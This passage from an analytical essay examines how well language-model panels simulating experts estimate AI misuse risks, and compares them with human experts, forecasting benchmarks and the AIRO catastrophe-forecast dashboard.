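| BountyBench | 10 | 0.95–0.97 | 5.7–6.1 | 12.3 |
| Cybench | 20 | 0.97–0.98 | 4.5–4.9 | 20.0 |
| CyberGym | 23 | 0.91–0.93 | 4.9–5.6 | 16.7 |

Two of the open models did about as well. The third, Llama-4 Maverick, had a correlation of only 0.74 on Cybench.

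The estimates depended heavily on the information the models were given. When Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the AI systems and the benchmark, the correlation was −0.22 on Cybench and −0.40 on CyberGym. With full information, it rose to 0.97 and 0.92. Most of the gain came from naming the systems. The models do not seem to have simply memorized the scores, because their errors were about three to four times as large when they were asked to recall the Cybench scores without any context.

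These tests are easier than judging misuse, because the panel sees many similar scores and only has to place the missing one among them. On CyberGym, the largest errors came when the hidden system had outperformed every system the panel could see. Estimating how often people will carry out biological attacks with future AI models requires extrapolating much further from the evidence.

### What a correlation can hide

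A high correlation doesn't show that the overall level of the estimates is right, as with Seaver and Stillwell's estimates for causes of death. In the benchmark tests the level was about right, with average errors of around 5 percentage points. That error is small when success rates range from 0 to 90%, but it would make an estimate useless for an attack with a 0.1% chance of happening.

A high correlation doesn't guarantee the right order either. Suppose an analyst adds an ordinary cyberattack, which happens 0.1 times a year, to scenarios A, B and C. A simulated panel estimates that attack and A perfectly but swaps the values for B and C, giving B 0.004 and C 0.001. The correlation is still 0.999 because the ordinary attack is so much more frequent than the other scenarios, but the panel's ratio of C to B is wrong by a factor of 16.

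Something similar happened on BountyBench, where the tasks are finding, exploiting and repairing security flaws. AI systems are much better at repairing flaws than at finding them, so just guessing the average for each kind of task gives a correlation of 0.79. Within each kind, the panels' correlation averaged only 0.71. A panel could also be good at telling cyber routes from biological ones but much worse at ranking the routes within each group. Analysts who want a ranking should therefore check the order within groups and measure errors on a logarithmic scale.

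### Simulated and human experts

Lorenz and Fritz also used simulated panels to repeat SaferAI's workshop on criminals who attack a large company. The workshop's two human panels had differed by an average of 16.6 percentage points. The GPT-5.1 panel differed from the first human panel by 5.0 points, and the Opus 4.1 panel by 12.8, mostly because its estimates were higher. Both simulated panels were closer to the first human panel than the second human panel was, but this partly reflects how much the humans disagreed.

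Murray and colleagues compared their own simulated experts with the nine human experts who assessed the extortion scenario. The two groups gave similar probabilities of success, but the simulated experts often predicted much less uplift in quantities such as the number of attackers, so their estimates of total risk were lower. This gap grew as the test problems that the AI was assumed to solve got harder. The simulated experts were also less uncertain than the humans, especially about the most capable AI, where the two groups differed most. Nobody knows which group was closer to the truth.

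When Lorenz and Fritz reran the same scenario, the direction of the difference depended on the model. These are the median estimates for the most capable AI:

| | Baseline without AI | Human experts | GPT-5.1 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per attacker a year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |
| Attempts a year (calculated) | 2,000 | 12,000 | 8,400 | 158,000 |
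| Increase over the baseline | – | 6 times | 4.2 times | 79 times |

The calculated rows are approximate because they are products of medians. The panelists' written reasons don't explain why the two models' numbers differ so much, since both models' reasons include the same obstacles, such as law enforcement and a saturated market for extortion.

Differences like these can change the order of scenarios. Suppose a second scenario has the same expected loss without AI, and all the panels agree that AI raises the attackers' chance of success from 15% to 75%, since they mostly agree about probabilities. If AI affects extortion only through the number of attempts, extortion ranks first on the human experts' figures (a 6-fold increase against 5-fold), second on GPT-5.1's (4.2-fold against 5-fold), and first by a wide margin on Opus 4.1's. The order is most likely to change when AI brings more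 attackers into one scenario and makes attacks more successful in the other, and SaferAI's nine scenarios include both patterns. If the uplift in both scenarios came from extra attackers, an error that affected them equally would cancel out.

Ranges that are too narrow make a ranking look more certain than it is. Suppose a panel estimates that scenario A has three times the expected harm of scenario B. If that ratio is typically wrong by a factor of 10, there is a 32% chance that B has the greater expected harm. But if the panel's ranges imply a typical error of only a factor of 2, the chance appears to be 6%, and a developer may see no reason to investigate further. In the three benchmark tests, the panelists' ranges contained the true value in 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark.

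### A dashboard of catastrophe forecasts

On 11 September, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a public dashboard of forecasts by language models. According to the institute's project page, *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), each model does its own web search and submits probabilities with a short rationale and its main sources. The forecasts are updated weekly.

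AIRO uses the four eligible models with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, with no more than one model per family. At launch these were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5. The dashboard shows each model's forecasts and their unweighted median. For a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population, the medians on 10 September were:

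| Period | Catastrophe caused by AI | Catastrophe from any cause |
|---|---|---|
| Within 12 months | 0.01% | 0.04% |
| By 2030 | 0.47% | 1.1% |
| By 2050 | 6% | 8.5% |
| By 2100 | 12.3% | 19% |

The four models' forecasts of the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). Their median was three times the 2% that the experts on the institute's human panel gave for a similar question. Judged against human answers, SaferAI's simulated experts gave estimates that were too low, so no single correction would turn a model's answer into an expert's.

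AIRO also includes questions about cumulative harm from human-caused epidemics and cyber incidents. A threshold, such as 100,000 deaths or $220 billion, can be reached through deaths or equivalent illness or economic damage. Dividing one model's probability for epidemics by its probability for cyber incidents at the same threshold would come close to comparing two misuse routes. But because the harm is cumulative, many ordinary cyberattacks could add up to the threshold, and some raters in the MIT study apparently counted them this way.

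The values have changed since the launch. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026), a column dated 23 September, gave the chance of an AI catastrophe as under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. The 2050 figure had fallen by more than a percentage point in less than two weeks, while the figure for catastrophes from any cause was still 8.5%. With only four forecasts, a change in one model's answer can move the median that much, so the drop is weak evidence that the risk changed.

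The panel's membership changes too. The blogger Zvi reports in *AI #195* that newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, have since come out. If the institute follows its own selection rule, these will replace older models, and the forecasts may shift even if nothing else changes. Running the old and new panels side by side for a few weeks would show how much of any shift came from the replacement.

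### How accurate are the models?

The institute bases its main argument for trusting AIRO on ForecastBench, its own forecasting test. In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that superforecasters still had a modest lead over the best model. By July 2026, the institute was reporting a tie in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

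Tournament results support the same conclusion. Figures in *AI forecasting in 2026* show professional forecasters ahead of the bots in all four quarterly comparisons from mid-2024 to mid-2025, though one of those leads could have been due to chance. In September 2026, AI systems took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Startups and hobbyists build the best of these systems by adding their own tools and data to general models. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* estimates that general models are about six months behind these specialized systems.

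Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the tie between language models and human forecasters on ForecastBench. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the benchmark's human results come from a single exercise in 2024, so improving models are being compared with a fixed record. The company has a commercial interest in the answer, but the objection is fair because comparing forecasts made on different questions in different years requires a statistical adjustment.

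Another objection is that a model can score well on some of ForecastBench's questions by staying close to a market price. Epoch AI describes two types of question, some taken from prediction markets and others generated from databases on subjects such as armed conflict and the economy. For market questions, forecasters see the current market price. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The copier line* that none of the 527 forecasters tested by 11 August had reliably beaten that price, and 442 had done worse. An interviewer asking about catastrophic misuse has no reliable price to give the model.

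The time horizons differ as well. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* noted this spring that the questions resolved so far were mostly short-term. Models are especially good at questions with plenty of past data. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a writer who works with an AI forecasting company says a model can do in half an hour the research and analysis that would take him a week. Much of that advantage disappears when there are hardly any past cases to collect.

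Misuse questions are also often conditional, for example "How often would this attack succeed if criminals had a model that could solve this problem?" Astral Codex Ten reports, based on conversations with the institute's staff, that models did significantly worse on conditional questions in the institute's test about a year earlier. The staff expect gradual improvement and are preparing a new test. Both human and AI forecasters have also underestimated AI progress year after year, which is a reason to distrust any misuse estimate that depends on what future models can do.

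Much of this also applies to people. Superforecasters earned their reputation on short-term questions, and no specialist has a record of correctly predicting catastrophic misuse. The lack of precedent therefore lowers confidence in both human and model panels. It is a reason to prefer humans only where they have information the models lack, such as how a particular group of attackers makes decisions. Harford also notes that AIRO covers smaller losses, which are observable and may provide evidence about larger ones.

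The institute is working on another kind of check with Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game Civilization. Researchers can change one thing in a saved game, replay it many times and count how often each outcome follows. These counts could supply true ratios between the probabilities of unlikely outcomes, which no historical record of catastrophic misuse can. Because the game is much simpler than the real world, a model that failed the test would be hard to trust on misuse, and much more evidence would be needed to trust one that passed.

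### Five personas are not five experts

Lorenz and Fritz found that most of the variety in estimates comes from the model rather than the personas, which are meant to bring different bodies of knowledge to the question. In the first round of the extortion study, estimates differed by 2.4 percentage points between personas on the same model, and by 4.8 points between models given the same persona. After the mediator's summary, these differences fell to 0.5 and 4.4 points. In the workshop on attacks against a large company, replacing the five specialists with five identical "superforecasters" changed the panel's average estimates by only 2 to 3 points.

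Telling a model to adopt an outlook has a similar weakness. The institute's staff told Astral Codex Ten that a model instructed to assume fast AI progress raises its estimates on every AI question without working out what the assumption implies for each.

The number of panelists can therefore give a false impression of how much evidence there is. If the errors of any two personas have a correlation of 0.9, a panel of five and a panel of fifty are both worth about 1.1 independent experts. Using different models helps, but they share much of their training data, and AIRO's four models came from only two companies. If the errors of those four had a correlation of 0.6, they would be worth about 1.4 independent experts.

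Discussion can make this worse by removing a correct minority view. The briefing for the extortion study gave an average ransom of $550,000 when the victim pays and a payment rate of 30%. The question was meant to be about the first figure, and the human experts understood it that way. In each simulated panel, four of the five panelists multiplied the two numbers and started from $165,000. The fifth panelist in the Opus 4.1 panel started at $575,000, then dropped to $275,000 after the mediator reported that one estimate was much higher than the rest. When Lorenz and Fritz clarified the question, all ten panelists started within 6% of $550,000.

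They conclude that the spread of first-round answers and the disagreement between models are better signs of uncertainty than the final spread within a panel. An analyst should therefore run at least two or three models from different developers and publish each model's results separately.

Like language models, human experts aren't independent of one another. Ratios remove some of the shared errors in both groups, but not an error about a single route. Models have probably been trained on far more text about actual cyberattacks than about actual biological attacks, and if this biases them, it may bias all of them in the same direction.

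### Saving the experts' time

The Forecasting Research Institute describes automated forecasting as a supplement to human elicitation. One of the safest ways to use it is to test the questions. If a simulated panel's answers fall into two clusters, the analyst can read the reasons, see whether the question has two meanings, and correct the wording before any expert spends time on it. Finding and fixing the confusion about ransoms cost a few dollars.

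Models could also screen pairs of routes, so that experts judge only the contested ones. With 24 routes, the analyst would ask several models for the ratio for each of the 276 pairs, asking each question in both directions and in a new conversation. A pair would go to the experts if the models disagreed about which route was more likely, if their ratios were close to 1, or if reversing the order of the two routes would change a decision. If this left 60 pairs, each expert would have about two hours of work.

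The models may all agree and still be wrong. To check for this, the experts should also judge a random sample of the pairs that the models seemed to settle, without seeing the models' answers. Twenty extra pairs would take 40 minutes. If the experts agreed with the models on the order of all twenty, they could still disagree on up to about 14% of the remaining pairs (the upper limit at 95% confidence). That much disagreement may be acceptable for routes near the bottom of the list, but not for choosing which route to guard against first.

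Analysts could also divide the work by type of question. Based on SaferAI's evidence, simulated experts could estimate the chance that each step succeeds, while humans estimate the number of attackers, their attempts and the damage. This evidence comes from only one cyber scenario, so analysts would need to repeat the comparison before relying on it for biological or chemical misuse. Murray and colleagues also had a human expert review all the simulated estimates for implausible values. A reviewer may well catch one absurd number but miss a set of estimates that are all somewhat too low.

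Language models could provisionally update a human panel's estimates between meetings. Lorenz and Fritz used language models to repeat a 2019 study of how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels, then added observations from after 2018. GPT-5.1's median estimates fell by 11 to 28%, though the researchers don't claim that a fall of this size was correct. Suppose a human panel had judged misuse scenario A to be 10 times as likely as scenario B, and new evidence halved the ratio given by a panel simulated by a model from 6 to 3. The analyst could halve the human panel's ratio to a provisional 5 until the experts met again, taking only the proportional change from the model.
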